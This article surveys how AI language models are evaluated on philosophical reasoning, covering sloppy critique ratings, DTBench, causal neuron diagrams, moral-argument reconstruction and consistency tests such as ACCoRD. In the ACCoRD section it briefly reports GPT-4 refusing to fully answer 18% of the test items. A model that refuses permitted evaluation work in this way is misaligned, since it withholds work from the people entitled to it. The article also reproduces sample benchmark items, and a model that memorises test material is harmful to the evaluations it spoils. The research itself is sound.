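# Training AI systems to avoid philosophically sloppy answers, and testing their philosophical ability

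## What makes an answer to a philosophical question sloppy

A philosophically sloppy answer sounds reasonable but rests on an unexamined, irrelevant, empty or invalid step. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluently about free will or the basis of morality, which makes such steps hard to notice. Researchers have begun to test how carefully models reason about philosophy, and some have tried to train them to reason better. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026. It is difficult because philosophers have rarely agreed on the answers to their own questions, so researchers have no answer key for testing models and no clear standard for training them.

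The phrase "philosophically sloppy answers" comes from *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought. The writer wants developers to train AIs out of giving such answers and to design tests of philosophical ability, but uses the phrase only once and does not define it. The working definition above is based on the faults that researchers mark down when they grade philosophical arguments.

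Interest in the subject comes largely from people who expect to ask AI systems for advice that no experiment can check. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, hope that AI will help people manage the risks of AI itself, for instance by working out how to govern advanced systems or how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation that involve them. Once models do this work as well as human experts, they might produce far more of it than unassisted people do, so it matters a great deal whether they gain this ability early relative to the dangerous ones. The ability currently lags, and Cooper and colleagues cite the early 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged AI agents significantly worse than human experts in judgement and reliability, but exceptionally strong on problems where progress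 is easy to check. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if people hand large decisions to AI, most of the value of the future may depend on moral questions about which philosophers are nowhere near agreement.

### The Aunt Dahlia argument

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected texts that defend some claim (positions), objections to those texts (critiques) and expert ratings of the objections. The dataset now goes by the name LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. One of its positions concerns the gap between "is" and "ought". The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed, in the summary that *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives, that purely factual premises never entail a normative conclusion, that is, a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The step needs a further premise that is itself normative. The author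 of the position claims to have managed without one, using characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The author adds that both premises are descriptive, since the first is about what a person believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true, but the conclusion is that Bertie has a moral obligation.

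According to two critiques in the dataset, the argument is valid but does not bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". The first critique's reason is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The second's is that the conclusion follows only if premise 2 includes the normative claim that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Three experts rated each critique from 0 to 1. They gave the first critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, gave the first critique 0.9.

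That objection fails because the moral content comes in with premise 2. Premise 1 only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The word "ought" appears in it as part of that description, much as "Tom believes in ghosts" contains the word "ghosts" without implying that there are any. Someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept premise 1 but not both premises, because together they imply that Bertie has an obligation.

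In its written reasoning, Opus 4 noted the decisive fact, that premise 1 describes what someone believes. It then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content", called this a well-known fallacy and praised the critique as insightful. It did not consider whether an "ought" inside a reported belief can support a conclusion in the same way as an "ought" that the speaker asserts. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion with very little thought. They found that techniques such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly, which removed some but not all of these failures.

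Philosophers are still arguing about inferences of this type. Nelson's *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (2007) discusses one by Stephen Maitzen that starts from the premise that some ethical sentences are true. Maitzen holds that this premise is about ethics but is not itself an ethical sentence, because it does not entail that any particular thing has a moral property. By the same test, premise 2 of the Dahlia argument, taken alone, is also descriptive, because it could be true of an aunt with no moral opinions.

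Pigden (2026), a philosopher at the University of Otago, answered an argument of Nelson's that also relies on the notion of truth in a conference talk. If truth is "transparent", so that calling a statement true amounts to asserting it, the argument is valid, but its premises use the word "ought" as well as mentioning it, so they already include a moral claim. If someone can instead call a statement true without officially knowing what it means, the argument is invalid until its defender adds a premise, and that premise contains an "ought" on which the conclusion depends.

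The objection to premise 2 is close to Pigden's view, and a follower of Maitzen might contest it. Neither would use the objection to premise 1, so a grader can mark that objection down without first settling the is-ought problem. Opus 4's rating was careless regardless of who is right about Hume.

### Kinds of sloppiness

Opus 4 recognised a familiar point but did not check whether it applied. Cooper and colleagues' rubric, the scoring guide for LMCA's raters, describes several other mistakes. The last four examples below are adapted from examples in the rubric.

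- Accepting a familiar point without checking it: a model knows that an "ought" does not follow from an "is", spots the word "ought" in a premise and declares the argument refuted.
- Attacking a claim the author did not make: the author writes that the single transferable vote resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post, and the critic replies that it elects more extreme candidates.
- Ignoring a hedge: the author writes that the ability to remember everything makes AI agents *potentially* very dangerous, and the critic describes a harmless agent with an excellent memory.
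- Appealing to authority: the author defends dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above matter, and the critic replies that most philosophers reject it.
- Saying nothing in serious-sounding words: the critic complains that the author ignores the "nuanced complexities" of the issue and does not name one.

An answer can have any of the last four faults without containing a false sentence. The single transferable vote may indeed elect more extreme candidates, but that doesn't affect the author's claim about tactical voting. The harmless agent with the good memory may be a counterexample to the claim that such memory *necessarily* makes an agent dangerous, but nobody made that claim. This is one reason why checking a model's statements for factual errors is a limited test of its philosophical ability.

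The rubric's test for empty language is also more specific than a general rule against padding. Raters do not penalise an extra sentence of explanation, or the remark about nuanced complexities if the critic goes on to identify them and explain why they are a problem for the author. Bare disagreement gets little credit. If an author writes that 10% of people have some property and that this is not many, a critic who replies that 10% is quite a lot adds no information unless they also explain why it is a lot in that context.

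*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) provides more evidence that models accept points too readily. In the study, one instance of a model attacked a definition with counterexamples and another repaired it, repeating the exchange for thousands of cycles across 20 concepts. Human experts and a model judge both rejected many of the counterexamples, but the model judge accepted roughly twice as many as the experts did. Its verdicts on individual counterexamples agreed moderately well with the experts', which suggests that it could tell better counterexamples from worse ones but set its standard too low. It is harder to say whether the judge was lenient because, like Opus 4, it failed to check.

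### Conceptual questions

Sloppiness of these kinds can occur in any subject. In engineering, though, the bridge eventually gets built, and a careless step has a chance of showing up in the result. Cooper and colleagues use the term "conceptual question" for questions where this kind of correction is missing. A conceptual question has two properties:

- Nobody has realistic access to a true answer against which to check a proposed one, and there is no widely accepted method for finding it.
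- People can nevertheless make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Most philosophical questions are conceptual in this sense, because people disagree about what would settle them. Examples include whether people have free will, which moral theory is best and whether a given AI model is conscious. Mathematical questions are not conceptual, since mathematicians agree on what would settle even an unsolved problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. Nor are many empirical questions, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Finding out may take years, but researchers know roughly which studies they would have to run. The second property excludes questions on which argument makes no progress, such as pure matters of taste.

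Many real problems mix the two sorts. Someone designing a voting system may want to know whether a set of desirable conditions is inconsistent, and a proof can answer that. They may also want to know which conditions a voting rule ought to satisfy, and whether a formal condition captures the ordinary idea of fairness behind it, which are conceptual questions. A model could produce a flawless proof and still answer the conceptual questions sloppily.

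### How language models learn, and the missing signal

In pretraining, one of several stages of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. The model picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument this way. As Cooper and colleagues remark, the text presumably contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning, and learning to predict it teaches a model to imitate either.

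In the next stage, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. This works for any topic, including philosophy, but it does not aim directly at good reasoning. According to *The Specification Trap*, records of what people chose are descriptive data and do not establish what they ought to have chosen. A rater may prefer a philosophical answer because its argument holds, because they like its conclusion, or because its prose sounds learned, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Cooper and colleagues worried that training models to please their users might damage the models' judgement, and that safety training might make them slower to question widely accepted ideas. In their comparison, however, the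 models with greater general ability were mostly also the better judges of arguments, so neither effect was strong enough to overturn this pattern.

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from a further stage of training, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, usually writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A program checks each attempt by comparing the result with the known solution or by running the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to read the reasoning, but careless habits still become less common over many thousands of attempts because careless steps tend to produce wrong results.

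This procedure fails on conceptual questions because no program can check whether, for example, premise 1 of the Dahlia argument is normative, so training does not penalize a model for skipping the hard step. Habits learned on mathematics also may not carry over by themselves. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without extended "thinking" before the answer. The thinking sometimes improved the models' ratings of critiques and sometimes made them worse, and the difference was generally small. Their best guess is that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and code and that it does not transfer well to conceptual questions. Developers have since replaced the models used in the comparison.

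A developer can use a judge instead of a checking program. Reinforcement learning needs a great many ratings, and human experts are slow to produce them. LMCA's raters needed about 5 to 15 minutes for even a short position and critique. A model can rate answers almost at once, but its mistakes carry over to the model being trained. If Opus 4 had supplied the reward for critiques of the Dahlia argument, training would have pushed another model towards the objection that three experts rated at or near zero.

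Newer models are better judges. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, with 73.6 points. The index is a weighted average of three tests, and judging LMCA's arguments counts for 60% of it. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is around 91. This average doesn't show how Opus 5 would rate the objection to premise 1, but its score is far enough below 91 that it could still make many similar mistakes.

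## Tests with a correct answer

Philosophy as a whole has no answer key, but quite a few philosophical questions have correct answers, and a test can be limited to those. For example, logic determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a student can describe Kant's view of lying correctly without deciding whether Kant was right. A program can easily mark the answers, so the test doesn't need a judge model or a panel of experts. It is harder to find questions of this kind that also test how well a model reasons.

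### General knowledge tests

General tests of language models have long included philosophy. MMLU, from 2020, has over 15,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, according to *MuBench* (2025), a paper on testing models in 61 languages. The subjects include philosophy, formal logic and moral disputes, as well as history, law and medicine. Many of the philosophy questions are about what a philosopher claimed, so a model can answer them by remembering a textbook. By the end of 2024, leading models were scoring around 90% on the whole test, and developers tend to stop using a test once their models do that well.

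Harder tests have not added much philosophy. GPQA consists of 448 difficult questions written by experts, all in biology, physics or chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, includes some philosophy, but only questions with a single answer that a grader can verify. Like MMLU, it also reports one score for many subjects, so a model could do badly on the philosophy with little effect on the total.

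### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, is a better source of questions. Its rival theories are precise enough that anyone can calculate what each one recommends, and the calculation can be difficult. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the usual version.

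There are two boxes. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor has guessed what the choice will be. The predictor put the million in box B if it expected one-boxing, and left box B empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent therefore receives one of four amounts:

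| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Someone who one-boxes has strong evidence that the million is there, and someone who two-boxes has strong evidence that it isn't. The expected payoffs, given each choice, are:

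- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) says that an agent should choose the action that would cause the best outcome. Nothing the agent does now can affect what is in box B. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is there. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so CDT recommends it.

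Anyone can check these two recommendations with arithmetic, even someone who thinks one of the theories is absurd, so "What does CDT recommend here?" has a correct answer. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, so there is no agreed answer to "What should you do?" *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* notes that two-boxing was the most popular answer in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, with about 39% choosing it. It also reports that all seven models tested in early 2026 one-boxed, but a test author has no grounds for marking them right or wrong.

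The same post includes a variant that would make a good question about EDT. The author asked the models whether their answers would change if box B might contain $1,001 instead of the million. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing, and a model that had only learned to associate EDT with one-boxing would get this wrong.

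EDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the accuracy is *p*, EDT recommends one-boxing in the variant only when *p* × $1,001 is greater than $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001, which requires an accuracy above 99.95%, compared with 50.05% in the original problem. The author's question did not specify the accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 assumed 99%, did the calculation and switched to two-boxing. Claude Opus 4.5 replied that one-boxing still wins if the predictor is reliable, which is correct under EDT if the accuracy is above 99.95%. Grok 4 calculated about the same expected payoffs as DeepSeek but still one-boxed. A test writer has to state the accuracy and name the decision theory for the question to have one right answer.

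### DTBench

The Decision Theory Benchmark, or DTBench, consists largely of questions about what a decision theory implies in a given situation. It grew out of a 2024 dataset by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, which separated capability questions, such as what causal decision theory would recommend in some scenario, from questions about which action the model itself prefers. Models that did better on the capability questions also tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory.

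The current version has 407 capability questions. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of them, and most are original, so a model is less likely to have seen them with their answers during training. Emery Cooper, also a specialist, checked every answer independently. Another 130 questions record models' own attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* explains that these attitudes can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI models, leaves these questions out of its DTBench scores because they have no objectively correct answers.

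All the questions are about what Epoch AI calls Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents do. A copy of the agent can take the predictor's place. Suppose two copies of the same model must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. CDT recommends refusing. But if one copy's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate too, EDT can recommend cooperating. Such situations are far-fetched for people but less so for software that runs in many copies at once, which is partly why Anthropic tests its models on the dataset.

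Even questions about what a theory recommends can be controversial. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke. CDT recommends smoking, since it doesn't cause cancer. The textbook claim is that EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Many defenders of EDT reply that the lesion works by giving people an urge to smoke. They argue that once a person has noticed the urge, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking too.

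Members of the DTBench team discussed the problem in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post about another of Anthropic's models. They said that the dataset includes very few cases like the Smoking Lesion because of this dispute, and that it does not assume that EDT recommends abstaining. They were also asked to cover functional decision theory (FDT), on which agents should choose as if they were determining the output of their decision procedure. FDT and EDT give the same answer to almost all of the existing questions. The team doubted that they could add a part that separates FDT from the closest version of EDT, because it is hard to construct cases where everyone would agree that the two differ. A test of this kind has to leave out questions where specialists still disagree about what their own theories imply, although careful reasoning is presumably most useful there.

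The comments also include one of the attitude questions, which illustrates how much less a question can measure without an answer key. Alice, a programmer, has asked her AI assistant whether a machine-learning program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no in all four attempts, which is nominally the CDT answer. But someone could prefer EDT and still think that an assistant has no duty to mention this, and the team describes the question as confounded. The capability questions avoid this problem because what a named theory recommends doesn't depend on the model's opinions.

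Random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions, which is higher than on MMLU, presumably because many of them have only two or three options. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. They believe a perfect reasoner would score 100% or extremely close to it.

The test is therefore nearly saturated, meaning that the best models have almost no room to improve on it. A difference of one percentage point between two of them is about four questions, so a few disputed or badly worded questions could account for it. Researchers can still use DTBench to find weaknesses in less capable models, but not to tell which of the leading models reasons best about decisions. Cooper and colleagues plan to remove saturated tests from the Conceptual Reasoning Index, where DTBench currently counts for 20%.

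Given its score of 98%, if Fable 5 makes a strange choice in a Newcomb-like situation, the reason is probably not that it can't work out what EDT and CDT recommend. The score doesn't show that models have become excellent philosophers, however. In the same round of testing, the best scores for judging arguments and for consistency were still well below what Cooper and colleagues think is achievable.

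### Causes in neuron diagrams

Decision theorists can derive an answer key from formulas. Philosophers who study causation have no agreed definition of a cause, but they agree about many cases. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) used this agreement as the standard for correct answers in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*. A neuron diagram shows simple units that fire or stay silent and that trigger or block one another. The philosopher David Lewis popularised these diagrams as a way to test theories of causation.

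In a much-discussed diagram, unit C fires and triggers D, which triggers E. Unit A fires at the same time as C and would have triggered E through B, but C blocks B. Asked what caused E to fire, most people answer C and D. Similarly, mains electricity lights a lamp even if a backup generator would have started the moment the mains failed. But this answer doesn't follow from the simple rule that C is a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. If C had not fired, A would have triggered B, and E would have fired anyway.

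Vervoort and Nikolaev translated 25 diagrams into plain text and asked models whether the final event happens and what causes it to happen or not to happen. For diagrams from a standard book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, the correct answer was the one Paul and Hall find intuitive. For the rest, Vervoort and Nikolaev used their own intuitions. They also constructed a new definition of "cause" that yields the listed causes in all 25 cases. The definition makes the answer key more systematic, but it doesn't independently support the intuitions, because it was devised to agree with them. Someone with different intuitions about a case could reject both the listed answer and the definition.

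GPT-4, tested in 2023 and early 2024, identified the causes correctly in 13 of the 25 diagrams and partly in two more. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, got one right. GPT-4 was much better at judging whether the final event happens, and got only two diagrams wrong. These totals are mainly of historical interest, because the sample is small, the authors marked the answers themselves, and much more capable models have since replaced both.

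GPT-4 made one of its mistakes on a diagram in which a chain of units leads from A to E, and E fires at the end of the chain unless F blocks it. GPT-4 worked out correctly that the chain was complete and that F did not fire. It then wrongly concluded that E did not fire, and gave F's inactivity as the main reason. Vervoort and Nikolaev remark that its answers "always seem to make perfect sense, at least on the surface". This mistake is easy to prove because the rules in the prompt determine whether E fires, so no theory of causation is needed.

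### Reconstructing moral arguments

A third source of answers is what philosophers have written. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* to test whether models can fill in the missing part of a moral argument. Most tests of "moral reasoning" measure whether a model's judgements match people's moral priorities. *Position* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, concludes that researchers have made substantial progress on this but have neglected whether models can apply a moral theory and justify the result.

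The benchmark covers three articles, on consequentialism (which evaluates actions by their results), deontology (which is about duties and prohibitions) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted arguments from the articles and rewrote them as explicit premises and conclusions. Reviewers rejected about a third of these arguments because the paraphrase was unfaithful, the premises did not justify the conclusion, or the conclusion was trivial. For each remaining argument, the model under test received either the premises or the conclusion and had to supply the other. It also received at least the relevant paragraph of the article.

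Kierans and colleagues illustrate their prompts with an argument about hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing of value in itself:

1. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure and no pain but cuts its user off from reality.
2. It is not irrational to refuse.
3. Refusing is rational because things like real friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable in themselves, independently of the pleasure they produce.
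4. So pleasure is not the only thing of value in itself.

Each line can be worded in many ways, so a program cannot just compare a model's answer with the key. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the model's claims to the key. Its matches agreed only moderately with a human marker's (Cohen's kappa was about 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's claims that match the key, with recall, the share of the key's claims that the model found. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

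Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). All of them were better at finding premises than conclusions, by 0.08 on average, and giving them the whole article made little difference. The scores look poor partly because F1 falls sharply when a model gives a long list. The standard prompt called for every conclusion that the premises support, but the key contains only one. A model that lists four conclusions, one of them correct, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4.

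Kierans and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and found roughly how models were losing points. The models often listed three to six conclusions. When the answer key combined two claims in one sentence, they often gave each claim separately, and the judge gave no points because neither half matched the whole. Sometimes they stated the conclusion more generally than the key did. There was no sign of another possible explanation, that Opus 4.5 was refusing to engage with moral theories it disliked.

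The researchers then varied the prompts, using five newer models. Telling a model how many premises to find had the largest effect:

| Model | Asked for all premises | Told the number of premises | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Asking for only the most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200, since a single wrong guess scores zero. A short explanation of what counts as an argument's conclusion raised three models' scores by roughly 0.07 to 0.11 when the prompt also named the theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score stayed about the same.

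In another experiment, the models had to find the conclusion without seeing any of the article. Removing the article barely lowered their scores and often raised them. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.544 to 0.679 on prompts that named the theory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by between 0.13 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. Kierans and colleagues infer that models already know these well-known arguments and don't need the passage. They may be right, but the prompt still included the premises, and a model that had never seen the argument might have worked out the conclusion from them. Testing models on unpublished arguments would help distinguish memory from inference, which this experiment cannot do.

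For a fairer comparison, the researchers told every model how the scoring worked and, where relevant, how many premises to find. The average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09, almost entirely because it was better at finding conclusions. The researchers are cautious about this lead because they chose the judge by checking its marks on answers from two other models, and it may be less accurate on different styles of writing. They also have no scores from human experts, so it is unclear whether 0.58 is a good score.

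### Right answers and the reasons for them

On a test with an answer key, a wrong answer is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a correct one. GPT-4's claim that E did not fire was wrong whichever account of causation is correct, and a model that misreports what CDT recommends has made a mistake even if CDT is false. But a model can reach a correct answer by recall, a lucky guess or a bad argument. Asking models to show their reasoning helps only if someone can evaluate it.

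The argument about hedonism shows that a key can even penalise better reasoning. Lines 1 and 2 are enough to show that something besides pleasure and pain matters. Line 3 adds that friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves, which a hedonist denies, and if that is true, the argument doesn't need the machine. A model that left out line 3 would give a shorter argument that assumes less of what it is meant to prove, but its score would fall from 1 to 0.8 because it would find only two of the three premises in the key.

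A grader using an answer key would also give the same mark to the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, since both conclude that the argument is valid but does not derive an "ought" from an "is". The experts rated the critiques very differently because they were judging the reasons given for that conclusion.

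## Tests of consistency

Researchers can sometimes prove that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. They ask it related questions and check whether the answers could all be true together. If not, at least one answer is wrong. This works for conceptual questions as well as factual ones, and a program can run the check.

Testers usually put the questions to separate instances of the model, so that it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends comparing answers from separate conversations on the grounds that both questions are about the same world, so the two prompts are two attempts to measure one set of beliefs. If the answers conflict, either the model's beliefs are inconsistent or its answers don't report them accurately. Both are problems for someone who wants advice from the model.

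*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that developers mostly train models to answer each prompt well on its own. Such training does little to discourage answers that contradict what the model says elsewhere.

### A worked example

Consider two claims:

- A: Nobody has free will.
- A and B: Nobody has free will, and nobody deserves to be punished.

Suppose a model gives the first claim a probability of 0.30 and, in another conversation, gives the second 0.40. The first claim is true whenever the second is, so the second can't be more probable. The probability of A must equal the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B", so the model's numbers would give "A and not B" an impossible probability of −0.10. A model could easily make this mistake because the second claim sounds like a worked-out philosophical position, while the first is a bare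 denial. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The model has made a mistake whether or not people have free will. The error of each probability is its squared distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The table compares the sum of the two errors for the model's answers with the sum if it had answered 0.35 for both claims.

| | Total error of 0.30 and 0.40 | Total error of 0.35 and 0.35 |
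|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| A is true, B is false | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| A is false | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The consistent pair is more accurate in every row, so the model could have done better whichever row describes reality.

Inconsistent probabilities also expose a model to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in models' probabilities. In this example, a trader could pay the model 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and charge it 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true. The trader is then 10 cents ahead. If the second ticket pays out, so does the first, and the two payments cancel. If A is true and B is false, the trader gains another dollar.

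Nobody could settle a real bet on free will, and the imaginary bet can't be used to tell which of the two probabilities is wrong. The model could make its answers consistent by giving 0.35 and 0.35, or equally well by giving 0.90 and 0.20.

### Earlier tests

Researchers checked whether language models' answers were consistent with each other before anyone applied the method to philosophy. *BeliefBank* (2021) describes a system that collected a model's true-or-false answers and penalized each violated constraint, more heavily for more important constraints.

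Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed a more general use of consistency tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If a model is better than any person at some task, people can't judge its answers directly, but they can still notice when the answers break a simple rule. A strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. An inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that a model is weak at the task, because a chess engine can make such mistakes and still beat every human player.

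Tests score violations in several ways. *BaRDa* (2023) counts how often a model rejects the conclusion of an inference after accepting its premises. If it accepts the premises of 50 inferences and rejects five of the conclusions, its consistency is 90%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* records only whether a violation occurs, so probabilities that are off by 0.01 would count the same as probabilities that are off by 0.60. That is strict on a model whose probabilities vary slightly between conversations. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses no probabilities. The model writes something meant to meet a criterion, and a second call to the same model judges whether it does. For example, the model might write a counterexample to a definition of knowledge and then judge whether the case is a counterexample.

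### ACCoRD

ACCoRD, the Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains, applies the method to conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues had models generate nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types. Each constraint consists of questions and a rule that the answers should satisfy. The model being tested answers some questions with a numerical probability and others by ranking options by preference. The rule above, that A must be at least as probable as "A and B", is the researchers' own example.

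An automated pipeline checked the constraints. The researchers then checked and approved 567 of them (about 4%) by hand. Only these 567 count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index, where ACCoRD has a weight of 20%.

Checking by hand is important because a constraint about philosophy can itself be philosophically sloppy. Suppose that a model writes a constraint based on this inference:

1. What makes someone the same person over time is psychological continuity, such as memory and character.
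2. So a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine scans and destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

The inference is invalid. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several versions of the psychological view, and the narrowest requires the continuity to have its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain. Someone with that view can consistently accept line 1 and reject line 2, but the constraint would penalise them for giving line 1 a higher probability than line 2.

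Rules about preferences can be controversial in another way. A test might require a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z as well. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not work like this when several different values are at stake, even though the rule looks like plain logic. The rule about "A and B" is much less controversial.

ACCoRD scores run from 0, for random guessing, to 100, for perfect consistency. Adjusting for guessing makes a big difference, because two random numbers would satisfy the rule about "A and B" roughly half the time. The best models were still well below 100 in August 2026, and Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when they will saturate the test. They also caution that GPT-4's score is based on incomplete data, because the model refused to fully answer 18% of the items.

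Cooper and colleagues think that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people shouldn't trust its reasoning about them by default. *Latent Coherence* (2026) provides some support from questions where the truth is known. It tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, which says that

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B).

Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance to the view that consciousness depends only on how a system processes information. It assigns future AI an 80% chance of being conscious if that view is true and a 20% chance if it is false. By the law of total probability, its overall probability that future AI will be conscious should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%. If it outputs 70% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

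The seven models differed about 4.5-fold in how coherent they were. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong, but it was unrelated to how long the model had reasoned. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) found no strong correlation between incoherent behaviour and calibration (a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true). These findings are compatible, because calibration is an average over many answers, and a model can get the average right while contradicting itself on individual questions. Incoherence therefore seems more useful for finding answers to distrust than for predicting how accurate a model is overall. These results don't show that it works equally well in philosophy, where nobody can compare the incoherent answers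 with the truth.

### Framing and order effects

A simpler way to test consistency is to ask the same question in different words. Cheung, Maier and Lieder did this with moral dilemmas in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), and compared the models' answers with those of people in the United States. They found two biases:

- The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did when an action would break a moral rule but produce better results.
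- Most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question.

The second bias is more clearly a mistake. A model that answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" has given contradictory advice, if these are the only options. The preference for inaction could be a consistent moral view, since many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone would have to argue against that view to show that the models were wrong. Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the fine-tuning was probably the source of both biases.

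Newer models may do better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that framing effects are much smaller in the most capable models, although it studied probabilities and bets, not moral judgements. In one example, a model gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet pays $2 for every $1 staked, the expected profit per $1 staked is 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1, or $0.80. Rejecting the bet doesn't fit the stated probability, though it could be reasonable for someone who dislikes risk. The paper suggests that in less capable models, both responses can sometimes come from the same underlying estimate, which the model converts into numbers differently for each format.

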